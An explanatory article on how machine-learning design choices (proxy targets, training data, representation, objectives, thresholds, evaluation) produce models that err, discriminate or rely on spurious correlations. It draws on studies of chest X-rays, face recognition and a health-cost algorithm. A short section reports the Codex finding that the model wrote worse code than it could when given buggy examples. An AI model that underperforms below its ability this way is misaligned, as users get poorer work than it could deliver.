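# How the design of a machine learner can produce a model its developers did not intend: high error, discriminatory decisions and spurious correlations

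## How a learner's design can produce a model its developers did not intend

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. To build a spam filter by ordinary programming, someone has to write rules for what counts as spam. With machine learning, people collect emails that users have already marked as spam or not spam, and a program searches for a rule that reproduces those marks. The method suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily put into rules, such as reading an X-ray. A characteristic weakness is that a rule can reproduce every mark in the collection and still differ from what its developers intended.

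In *Learning by Design* (2021), Enni and Assent, two computer scientists at Aarhus University, distinguish the *learner* from the *model*. The learner is the program, together with its settings, that developers write. It takes in training data, a collection of inputs each paired with an answer (the *label*), and produces the model, the function that makes predictions or decisions in use. Developers shape the model only indirectly, through their decisions about the learner. Enni and Assent argue that these decisions amount to design, even though practitioners often make them on a hunch and don't record them.

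### Why examples leave a task open

A task with three yes-or-no features has 2³ = 8 possible inputs. If the training data cover six of them, four different rules fit the data perfectly, because a rule can give either answer on each of the other two. Collecting more data does little to close this gap in realistic cases. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos considers 100 such features and a million examples. The answers are then unknown for 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ inputs, and since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, the examples cover almost none of the possible inputs. Without some further assumption, no way of filling in the missing answers beats flipping a coin.

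The learner has to supply the assumption. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one model over others that fit the training data equally well ("bias" here has nothing to do with prejudice). Domingos is fairly optimistic, because real tasks are not random picks from all mathematically possible functions, and an assumption as general as "similar inputs have similar answers" often helps a lot. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, are less optimistic, because infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set and developers can only partly control which of them training will find.

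Enni and Assent argue that examples under-specify the task, so developers must fill the gap with assumptions, and poor assumptions can leave the model *misaligned* with their intentions. They say such a model may err often, make socially discriminatory decisions, or rely on unstable or spurious correlations, such as a coincidence in the training data that no longer holds when the model is used. They ran no experiments, and their scheme for documenting choices identifies where things can go wrong but not how often they do.

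### Eight design choices

The scheme has eight questions, and a developer answers each with a design choice. Suppose a company builds a model that sorts chest X-rays for hospitals, putting images that suggest pneumonia at the top of the radiologist's pile. The company is invented, but several of its mistakes resemble real ones.

Design starts with the high-level objective, a statement of what the model is for. Enni and Assent want this statement to cover the kind of data, the task, the reason for the task and the setting of use. Our company writes only "find the patients who need care soonest". Its engineers then need something they can measure, so they use hospital records of which patients were admitted within a day. Admission is a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity that the model learns to predict in place of what the developers care about. Hospitals may admit uninsured patients less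 readily than insured patients with equally sick lungs. If they do, and something in the image, such as the make of scanner at a public clinic, is correlated with insurance status, the model will tend to discriminate against uninsured patients by ranking them lower, even though nobody programmed it to.

The training data come next, and they should show the desired behaviour in enough variety to rule out models that work for the wrong reasons. The company takes its images from a city hospital with many pneumonia patients and a research clinic with hardly any. Any mark that identifies the hospital therefore predicts pneumonia, so the model can rely on it.

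Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a neural network could identify which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rates were equal, the model did about as well on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, as on new ones from the original two. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the model scored higher on X-rays from the original two institutions but not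 on those from Indiana. This is quite strong evidence that the mix of training data caused the failure to generalize.

Data representation is the choice of what information about each example the learner receives. Many networks accept images of one fixed size, and Zech and colleagues shrank theirs to 224 by 224 pixels. If our company shrinks its images too far, faint patches of infection vanish and the error rate rises. The images can also retain misleading clues. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals, and Zech and colleagues found that their network had learned to detect it. Cropping the corner would have removed that clue, though perhaps not others. Processing can also add clues. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) warns that if images of sick and healthy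 patients are prepared differently, a model may use those differences to tell them apart.

The model type and architecture determine the family of functions through which the learner searches, and so part of its inductive bias. A linear model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It would make many errors in spotting a cloudy patch that can sit anywhere in either lung. A convolutional neural network is a better fit because it looks for the same small patterns all over the image and combines them into larger ones. But Enni and Assent recall experiments showing that these networks relied much more on texture than on shape to recognise objects in photographs, contrary to what developers had expected. The grain that a particular scanner leaves in an X-ray is also a texture, and a model that relied on it would have found another spurious correlation.

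With the optimization objective, developers decide how to compare one candidate model with another. The usual means is a *loss function* ℓ, which scores each prediction against the label, with higher scores for worse predictions. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization, looks for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

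where x stands for an input and y for its label. An average can hide a good deal. Say that 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia. A model that calls every one of them healthy is right 95% of the time. Its *false positive rate*, the share of healthy patients it flags, is zero, while its *false negative rate*, the share of pneumonia cases it misses, is 100%. If the loss charges the same for either kind of error, this useless model looks good. Averages hide groups of people as well. If 95% of the images come from adults, on whom the model is 97% accurate, and 5% from children, on whom it is 60% accurate, overall accuracy is still just over 95%. The 60% is the *worst-group accuracy*, and nothing in the average pushes the learner to raise it.

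The learning algorithm carries out the search for a model. Most neural networks use some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss. If the search stops too early, the resulting model has a high error rate. Enni and Assent hold that the algorithm implies no behaviour of its own, but they point to an indirect effect. Gradient descent needs a loss that varies smoothly, so developers may replace the loss they care about with a smoother approximation and later forget that they did.

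The model typically outputs a probability, and someone must decide how to present it to the radiologist. If our company flags only images that score above 50%, it may miss many true cases. When Zech and colleagues simulated a screening program, they instead set the threshold so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. A probability threshold is also hard to interpret unless the model is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of disease have it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a medical model that had learned from both X-rays and written reports. Its probabilities were overconfident, even though it ranked patients well for collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.839. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy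 one; guessing gives 0.5.) If a model tends to give sick women lower scores than equally sick men, a single threshold will miss more of the women. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such gaps to using one threshold for all patients.

The last step is performance evaluation. The standard check is a *held-out test*, in which developers set aside some examples from the same source as the training data and measure the model on them after training. Domingos warns that this test can mislead if developers keep adjusting the learner to improve its score. Our company has a worse problem, because its held-out images come from the same two hospitals as its training images and contain the same tokens. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both of their institutions, it reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those institutions and 0.815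 on the images from Indiana. Ranking patients by institution alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the first test.

An overall score also hides which patients the model performs poorly on. Pedersen and colleagues cite an older network for detecting collapsed lung that scored 0.940 on patients with a chest drain and 0.770 on patients without one. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so the network did best on patients who were already being treated and least needed it. The gap was much smaller in the newer model, 0.840 against 0.812, but the drain labels were unreliable. The researchers inspected five images by eye and found that three showed a drain the labels had missed.

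### What makes a correlation "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, because it arose by chance or because some third thing causes both. Machine learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang collected 287 papers on spurious correlations and *shortcuts* (a shortcut is the feature that carries the correlation, such as the metal token) and recorded the reasons each paper gave for objecting to them. Only 12 papers gave a reason based on causation. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. In 104 papers the reason was that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is socially or ethically harmful, and in 53 that a human doing the same task would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason, so these counts overlap.

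The token fails on every one of these grounds, but a correlation can fail on one and pass on another. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, and Bell and Wang treat that relation as real and stable. A filter for abusive posts that relies on it might generalize well but would still delete innocent posts about those groups. In medicine, a model might detect disease from a pattern that no radiologist has noticed, and hospitals would presumably welcome it. Even saying that a model generalizes means little without specifying which hospitals, scanners and patients it must handle, because no correlation holds under every conceivable change.

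Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the developer or user expects of the model. They studied published papers, which are better evidence of how researchers justify their work than of what engineers do, but the conclusion seems right. Even relying on the token is a fault only because somebody wanted the model to use the lungs instead. So a *spurious correlation* is best defined by intent, as a relation between input and label that holds in the training data but that the developers do not want the model to use, often because it fails elsewhere. A *stable feature* is a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same wherever people use the model.

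### Two senses of "misaligned"

Enni and Assent use "misaligned" broadly, for any departure from what the developers intended. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already described fairness and bias in machine learning as "fundamentally alignment problems". *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) also uses the term broadly, for observable breakdowns between a programmer and an AI coding agent that need correction or repair.

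*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (OpenAI, 2021), which describes Codex, a language model that writes programs, makes a stricter distinction between incompetence and misalignment. A system is incompetent if it fails at a task because it lacks the ability, and misaligned if it could do the task but does not. To make this testable, the paper sets two conditions for misalignment. The model must be capable of producing the output the user would prefer, and of distinguishing situations in which the user wants that output from those in which the user wants something else. An ability counts even if it takes a better prompt or a little extra training to bring it out.

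The researchers gave Codex three solved programming problems followed by a new one. Codex wrote worse code when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Instructing it to write correct code helped only slightly, and the gap was wider in larger models. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, since it could evidently write better code. They thought it unlikely that unfamiliarity with buggy prompts explained much of the gap, because the training data contained plenty of poor code.

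By this standard, an X-ray model that misses pneumonia because its engineers shrank the images too much is incompetent. A model is closer to misaligned if it relies on the token but would have relied on the lungs after a little more training.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take a position in between. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they say that misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, but they let "knowingly" cover any factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. Their first example is statistical bias against minority groups, such as a system that rejects a disproportionate share of those groups' loan applications. They call the harm a mistake instead if it depends on facts that the system never received. Discriminatory decisions can therefore count as misalignment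 for DeepMind as well as for Enni and Assent, whereas a high error rate that comes from missing information counts only in the broad sense. The broad sense is more practical for comparing causes, because it can be applied without first deciding what the model knew or could have done.

### Four views of the cause

Shah and colleagues trace misalignment either to wrong inputs to training or to flaws that arise inside the model for other reasons, such as inductive bias, and they admit that the two may be hard to separate. Researchers also explain the failures that Enni and Assent list in different ways. Some blame the data, because a learner reproduces the gaps, errors and coincidences in its examples. Others say that developers choose the wrong target, so even a model that predicts it perfectly does not do what they wanted. Some researchers instead blame the learner's inductive bias, which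 can favour a spurious pattern even when the data also contain a stable one. Still others blame *underspecification*, in which many different models do equally well on the same held-out test and chance factors, such as the random numbers at the start of training, determine which one the developers get.

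## The view that the data are to blame

The strongest argument for this view comes from how models are ordinarily trained. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) defines the average loss over the training data alone. Developers care about the cases the model will be used on, but the loss that the learner minimizes does not include them.

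The argument for blaming the data is that a learner can work as it should and still produce a model its developers did not intend. Suppose a set of photographs shows moles that look alike, half of them cancerous, and doctors have drawn an ink mark beside 80% of the cancerous moles and 20% of the harmless ones. A model that judges by the mole alone can do no better than 50%, while a model that follows the ink is right 80% of the time. A learner that ignored the ink would therefore be working badly, and the fault lies in the photographs. This argument no longer applies when the ink and the mole predict the label equally well, because the data then favour neither.

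### LeCun's tweets and the replies

The best-known statement of the view came from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. In June 2020 people were trying out PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, PULSE generates a new face that would look like the input when pixelated, rather than recovering the original face. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

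Andrey Kurenkov collected the exchange that followed in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), for the online magazine The Gradient. LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that PULSE made everyone look white because its network was trained on mostly white faces. He added that everyone would look African if the Duke team trained the same system on faces from Senegal.

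Some evidence supported this view. PULSE relies on a face generator called StyleGAN, and Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reports that the Duke team later cited a count of generated faces in which 72.6% were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. But by that count StyleGAN could produce Black faces, so the way PULSE searched for a match may also have contributed.

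Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun answered that he had never said *only* the data mattered, and he listed features, architecture, objective and deployment as other causes of societal bias. He still thought data were the main cause in modern systems. He argued that seven years earlier, engineers had mostly chosen by hand which features a learner would use, and bias could enter through their choices. Deep networks, he said, use raw inputs such as pixels, and choosing one standard architecture over another does not make a system favour any group of people. His preferred remedy was to show the learner equal numbers of examples from each category.

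Other researchers were unconvinced. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that equalizing the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. Maxim Raginsky wanted proof. Researchers normally explain what a network learns by the interaction of data, architecture, loss and training algorithm, and he saw no reason to explain bias differently. David Ha of Google argued that researchers compare designs on biased benchmarks (standard test sets), so the designs they keep come to reflect the same bias. If Ha is right, a bias that began in data can remain after the training set is changed. Much of the remaining argument was about LeCun's manner towards Gebru, and LeCun left Twitter about a week after his first tweet.

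### How faults get into data

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, comment that LeCun's claim was not necessarily false, but that it treated data as a fixed object and ignored the process that produced them. They identify seven sources of harm, three of which arise while people are making the training data:

- *Historical bias* is present when the data describe the world accurately but the world itself is the problem. Programs that learn the meanings of words from old newspapers and books, for example, pick up the stereotypes of the period.
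- *Representation bias* means that the data contain too few examples of some part of the population.
- *Measurement bias* means that the recorded features or labels are poor substitutes for what matters, or are poorer substitutes for some groups than for others.

The other four come from using one model for groups that need different ones, from training choices that widen gaps in performance, from unrepresentative tests, and from using a model for something other than its intended purpose. Only the unrepresentative tests are a data problem, and that problem is in the test data.

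Each of these faults needs a different repair. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague has trained a model to rate job applicants, using human ratings of earlier applicants, and it scores women low. He also collects more examples of women, but the model still scores women low.

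Their explanation treats a dataset as the product of two steps. Sampling determines who gets into the data, and measurement turns facts about those people into recorded features and labels. The researcher had a sampling problem, so more examples helped, but her colleague had a measurement problem, and every new rating he collected had the same fault as the old ones. Even a perfectly representative sample may not be enough. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults a medical model will serve, such a sample still gives the learner little data about them.

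### Too few examples of some people

Face analysis is the standard example of a poor sample. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. The usual benchmarks were unsuitable because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the people in one and 4.4% in another. If a system misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women in the second benchmark, those mistakes would add only about 1.5 percentage points to its overall error. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels.

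All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after each company had released a new version (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| System | Error, darker women, 2017 | Error, lighter men, 2017 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
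| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Neither system made errors on lighter-skinned men, but Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Public criticism probably spurred the three companies in the first audit to act, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's systems earlier, so their rate of improvement is unknown.

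How much of the original gap came from training data is less clear, because none of the companies had disclosed what data they used. Buolamwini and Gebru weakened one rival explanation, that the African photographs were worse. The South African photographs were consistent in pose and lighting and included people of many skin types, yet Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and no one else. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the whole cause, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

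Microsoft blamed the data when it announced a new version of its classifier in June 2018. It expanded its training and test sets and began collecting more images, but it also improved the classifier, so the fall in its error rate cannot be attributed to the changes in data alone.

More recent evidence comes from face recognition, a different task in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, an error that has contributed to wrongful arrests. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100.

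Large gaps in face recognition accuracy remain between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) summarizes NIST's results as of March 2025. Among the ten best systems, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. The best system falsely matched roughly one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, against one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because estimates for small groups are noisy and a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Overall accuracy has improved, with errors on one standard NIST test falling by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Some developers have narrowed their gaps between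 groups over several years, while others' have stayed the same or grown.

Training data are a plausible cause of part of this. Systems from Western developers have tended to do better on white faces and systems from East Asian developers on East Asian faces, a difference the Federation of American Scientists attributes to their training sets. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also names under-representation in training data as a possible cause of unequal false positive rates. For false negatives, where a system fails to match two photographs of the same person, it points to poor photography, such as under-exposure of dark skin. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, notes that when a system searches a whole database for a face, a group with more people in the database gives it more chances of a false match. NIST's own test database held 94,115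 East Asian women and 10,675 West African women, and retraining on better data would not remove the effect of such an imbalance.

Balancing a training set is also difficult. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset had equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the images. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that better balance reduces the gaps, but that studies conflict on how much of them comes from the data.

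### Labels that record past prejudice

A learner with plenty of examples from every group can still learn to discriminate if the people who labelled the examples discriminated. In the late 1970s a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the initial screening of applications. It was meant to save time and make selection more consistent, and it was judged by whether it gave the same grades as the human selectors. It agreed with them in 90–95% of cases, and the school came to rely on it. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated. The program gave lower scores to women and to applicants whose names did not look European, as the selectors had done.

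The program's author worked out its rules by studying past decisions, and a modern learner would do the same automatically. If the selectors marked down equally qualified women, then an applicant's sex predicts their decisions, and any method that reproduces those decisions accurately will use it. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data might not help much, because a first name or a girls' school carries the same information. Adding more old applications would not help either, because the same selectors had graded those too. The program was very accurate by the usual measure, which makes it an awkward case for the data view. One could equally say that the records were accurate and that the school was wrong to want them copied, which is closer to the view that developers choose the wrong target.

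### Traces of human judgment

Data can also mislead when nobody was prejudiced and every label is correct. Caruana and colleagues (2015) studied records of pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die and who could safely be treated at home. In these records, patients with asthma died less often than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

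A model trained on these records would rank asthmatics as low-risk, and a hospital that acted on its advice might send them home. The label, death or survival, was accurate, but it recorded what happened after doctors had intervened, and the hospital needed to know what would happen if they did not. More records of the same kind would have shown the same pattern. The hospital lacked data on asthmatics who went without intensive care, and no doctor could ethically withhold care to collect it. Caruana and colleagues instead proposed repairing the model, using a kind that displays the effect of each feature separately so that a doctor can spot the asthma effect and correct it by hand.

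Some skin cancer images contain surgical ink because dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial neural network for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on photographs of the same 107 harmless moles with and without ink. The network's false positive rate was about 16% without ink and 54% with it. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink, the rate fell to about 3%.

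Since the moles were the same, this is strong evidence that the ink caused the extra false alarms. It probably did so because the network had learned from photographs in which doctors had inked melanomas more often than harmless moles, although the test did not vary the training data. Unlike the metal token in chest X-rays, which only shows where a technician took the picture, the ink records a doctor's opinion of what the network is supposed to judge. It could therefore remain a good predictor at any hospital where doctors ink moles before photographing them. A network that relied on the ink would score well on a held-out test while adding little to what the doctor already thought.

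### What should follow if the data are to blame

If this view is right, correcting the fault in the data should eliminate the failure. A network trained on photographs without ink should not raise false alarms over ink, and an admissions program trained on fair decisions should make fair decisions. A failure that persisted after such a correction would be evidence against the view.

If the data alone are to blame, two learners given the same data should fail in the same way. Changing the architecture, the loss function or the optimizer might change the overall error rate a little, but the same groups should bear the errors and the same spurious correlations should appear. Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021) rejects this, arguing that the design of a model can itself amplify bias in the data. LeCun's more careful position, that data are the main cause among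 several, is harder to refute. It implies only that changing the data will usually make more difference than changing the learner, and whether it does depends on which changes are compared.

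## The view that developers ask for the wrong thing

The admissions program at St George's agreed with the human selectors, as its author intended. Some researchers think the most serious failures begin this way, before training, when developers decide what the model should predict and how to score its predictions.

A held-out test rarely reveals a poor choice of target, because developers label the test examples the same way as the training examples. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of using arrests as a stand-in for crime. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same offences, a model that predicts arrests will overstate the first group's crime but still appear accurate on a test that also counts arrests.

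### A health program that predicted cost

Many US health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used tool gave to 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers also had the tool's inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely see.

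The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. This target seemed reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers already record costs, and the program was partly meant to save money. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

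The model showed little bias when judged by cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

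Both findings can be true because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors also reduce care. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

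To estimate how many Black patients the tool was passing over, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict, so it does not show what a real model would achieve.

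In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target, and tested each on held-out data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
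| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Since nothing else differed, the target must have caused the near doubling in the share of Black patients. This is very clear evidence for the view that developers ask for the wrong thing. A defender of the data view might answer that labels are data, and Obermeyer and colleagues do describe their repair as changing the data, "specifically, the labels we give it". But the cost records were accurate, and the same hospital's records contained the better target, so somebody had to choose between the two.

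Doctors did little to correct the tool. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined cost with health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to put such improvements into a later version. The researchers also offered free help with other health care algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

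Progress since then is harder to establish. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) included the tool, Optum's ImpactPro, among eight consequential systems that were still in use. The paper gave the tool's target as health care costs but relied on the 2019 study for this, so it does not show whether Optum had changed the target. Oregon dropped a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate after critics found racial bias in a similar one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

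### An objective that leaves something out

A model can treat groups differently because of what its objective omits, even when its target is exactly what developers care about. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017; later version in *Science*, 2019) show this in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* with a hypothetical employer who predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés.

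Half of the applicants are in group A and half are in group B. Aptitude, y, follows a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 1 in A and −1 in B and a variance of 1 in both. The quality of a résumé, x, equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The learner does not use the applicants' groups. It looks for the straight line with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average of (prediction − y)².

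The slope of that line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

- Aptitude has a variance of 2 across all applicants, 1 from differences within the groups and 1 from the difference between their means.
- Noise adds 1, so x has a variance of 3.
- The noise is unrelated to aptitude, so the covariance of x and y is just the variance of y, 2.

The slope is therefore 2/3. Both x and y average zero, so the line passes through the origin and the prediction is (2/3)x. In group A the average résumé is 1, so the average prediction is 2/3, 1/3 below the true average of 1. In group B the average prediction is −2/3, 1/3 above the true average of −1. The gap between the groups' mean errors is −1/3 − 1/3 = −2/3, or about −0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

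The gap arises because a noisy résumé is only partly informative, so the prediction with the least squared error lies between what the résumé indicates and the average for all applicants. That lowers predictions for group A, whose members tend to be above the average, and raises them for group B. This happens even though the groups are the same size, every aptitude is correctly recorded, and the calculation assumes unlimited data. A line with a slope of 1 would close the gap, but its mean squared error would be 1 instead of 2/3, so a learner that minimizes squared error will not produce it. A curve can do slightly better than (2/3)x, although Thomas and colleagues describe that line as the best of all predictors, straight or curved. The best curve still leaves a gap of about 0.65.

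The gap in the example is partly due to the data. Data on more applicants would not shrink it, but more informative résumés would. If the variance of the noise fell from 1 to 0.1, the gap would shrink to about 0.1. Fitting a separate line to each group would close the gap, although résumés usually do not state an applicant's group. Unequal mean errors are only one definition of discrimination, and it can conflict with others.

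The same pattern appeared in real data. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 students to predict their grades in the first three semesters of university. They tried linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). All three methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women.

Their remedy is to let the user state a limit on bad behaviour directly. The user supplies a measure g, which is above zero when a model's behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. For the students, g could be the size of the gap between men's and women's mean errors minus 0.05 grade points, and δ could be 5%. The learner must then satisfy

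Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data, a is the learner and a(D) is the model it produces. The learner searches for an accurate model and then uses a statistical test, such as Student's t-test, to calculate how bad g might plausibly be given the limited data. It returns the model only if even this pessimistic estimate is within the limit. Thomas and colleagues call such learners *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. On the student data, their two Seldonian learners avoided the large errors in favour of men.

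They also simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. A standard learner often proposed doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian learner did not do so in any trial, and with three to six months of data it could still improve on the original treatment.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prevent harms the user never considered. It also does not fix a bad target. The health tool predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and white patients, so it might well have satisfied a limit on racial gaps in those predictions.

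### How developers arrive at a target

Passi and Barocas argue that targets like cost usually result from a series of practical compromises. They studied the data science team of a large US company, where one of them worked for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

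The team first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. Market research suggested that people with credit scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team tried to predict whose score was above 500. It had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, and these came as ranges such as 476–525, which straddled the threshold. The models did little better than a coin flip at separating people in that range, and the company halted the project.

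The change of target would have affected borrowers. A model that matched people to dealers would have given most applicants some chance of a loan, but it would also have copied the dealers' prejudices. The 500 threshold might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook, while hiding from them everyone who scored below it. Passi and Barocas found that the team did not explicitly debate such consequences, and that the available data and the price of buying more influenced the choice far more.

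This was one project, and it never produced a working model, but Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues found similar habits when they interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). The data scientists typically started from whatever data they had and replaced a target that proved too hard to predict. They cared whether a target captured the right thing, but they weighed that against how simple it was, how well a model could predict it, whether it would work at other sites and what resources it required. Medical cost does well on most of those criteria, which helps explain why it is a popular target.

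### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues argue that *predictive optimization* should count as illegitimate unless its developers can justify it. They use the term for machine learning that predicts something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. An example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

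Their most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring will not help if the student is leaving to move to another city. A decision can also change the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many decisions need only a prediction, just as a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem of that kind.

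Another objection is that people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 features, yet a simple model that used two was nearly as accurate. The remaining objections are that targets are poor proxies, training data do not match the people the system will judge, errors fall unequally on different groups, people cannot effectively contest decisions, and people learn to game the scores.

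Wang and colleagues checked all seven objections against each of their eight systems and found at least partial evidence that every objection applied to every system. This support is weaker than it sounds because they judged the evidence themselves and much of it was circumstantial, including all of the evidence for Velogica, a life insurance tool. They say they relied on circumstantial evidence partly because companies are secretive, which is plausible but does not make the evidence stronger.

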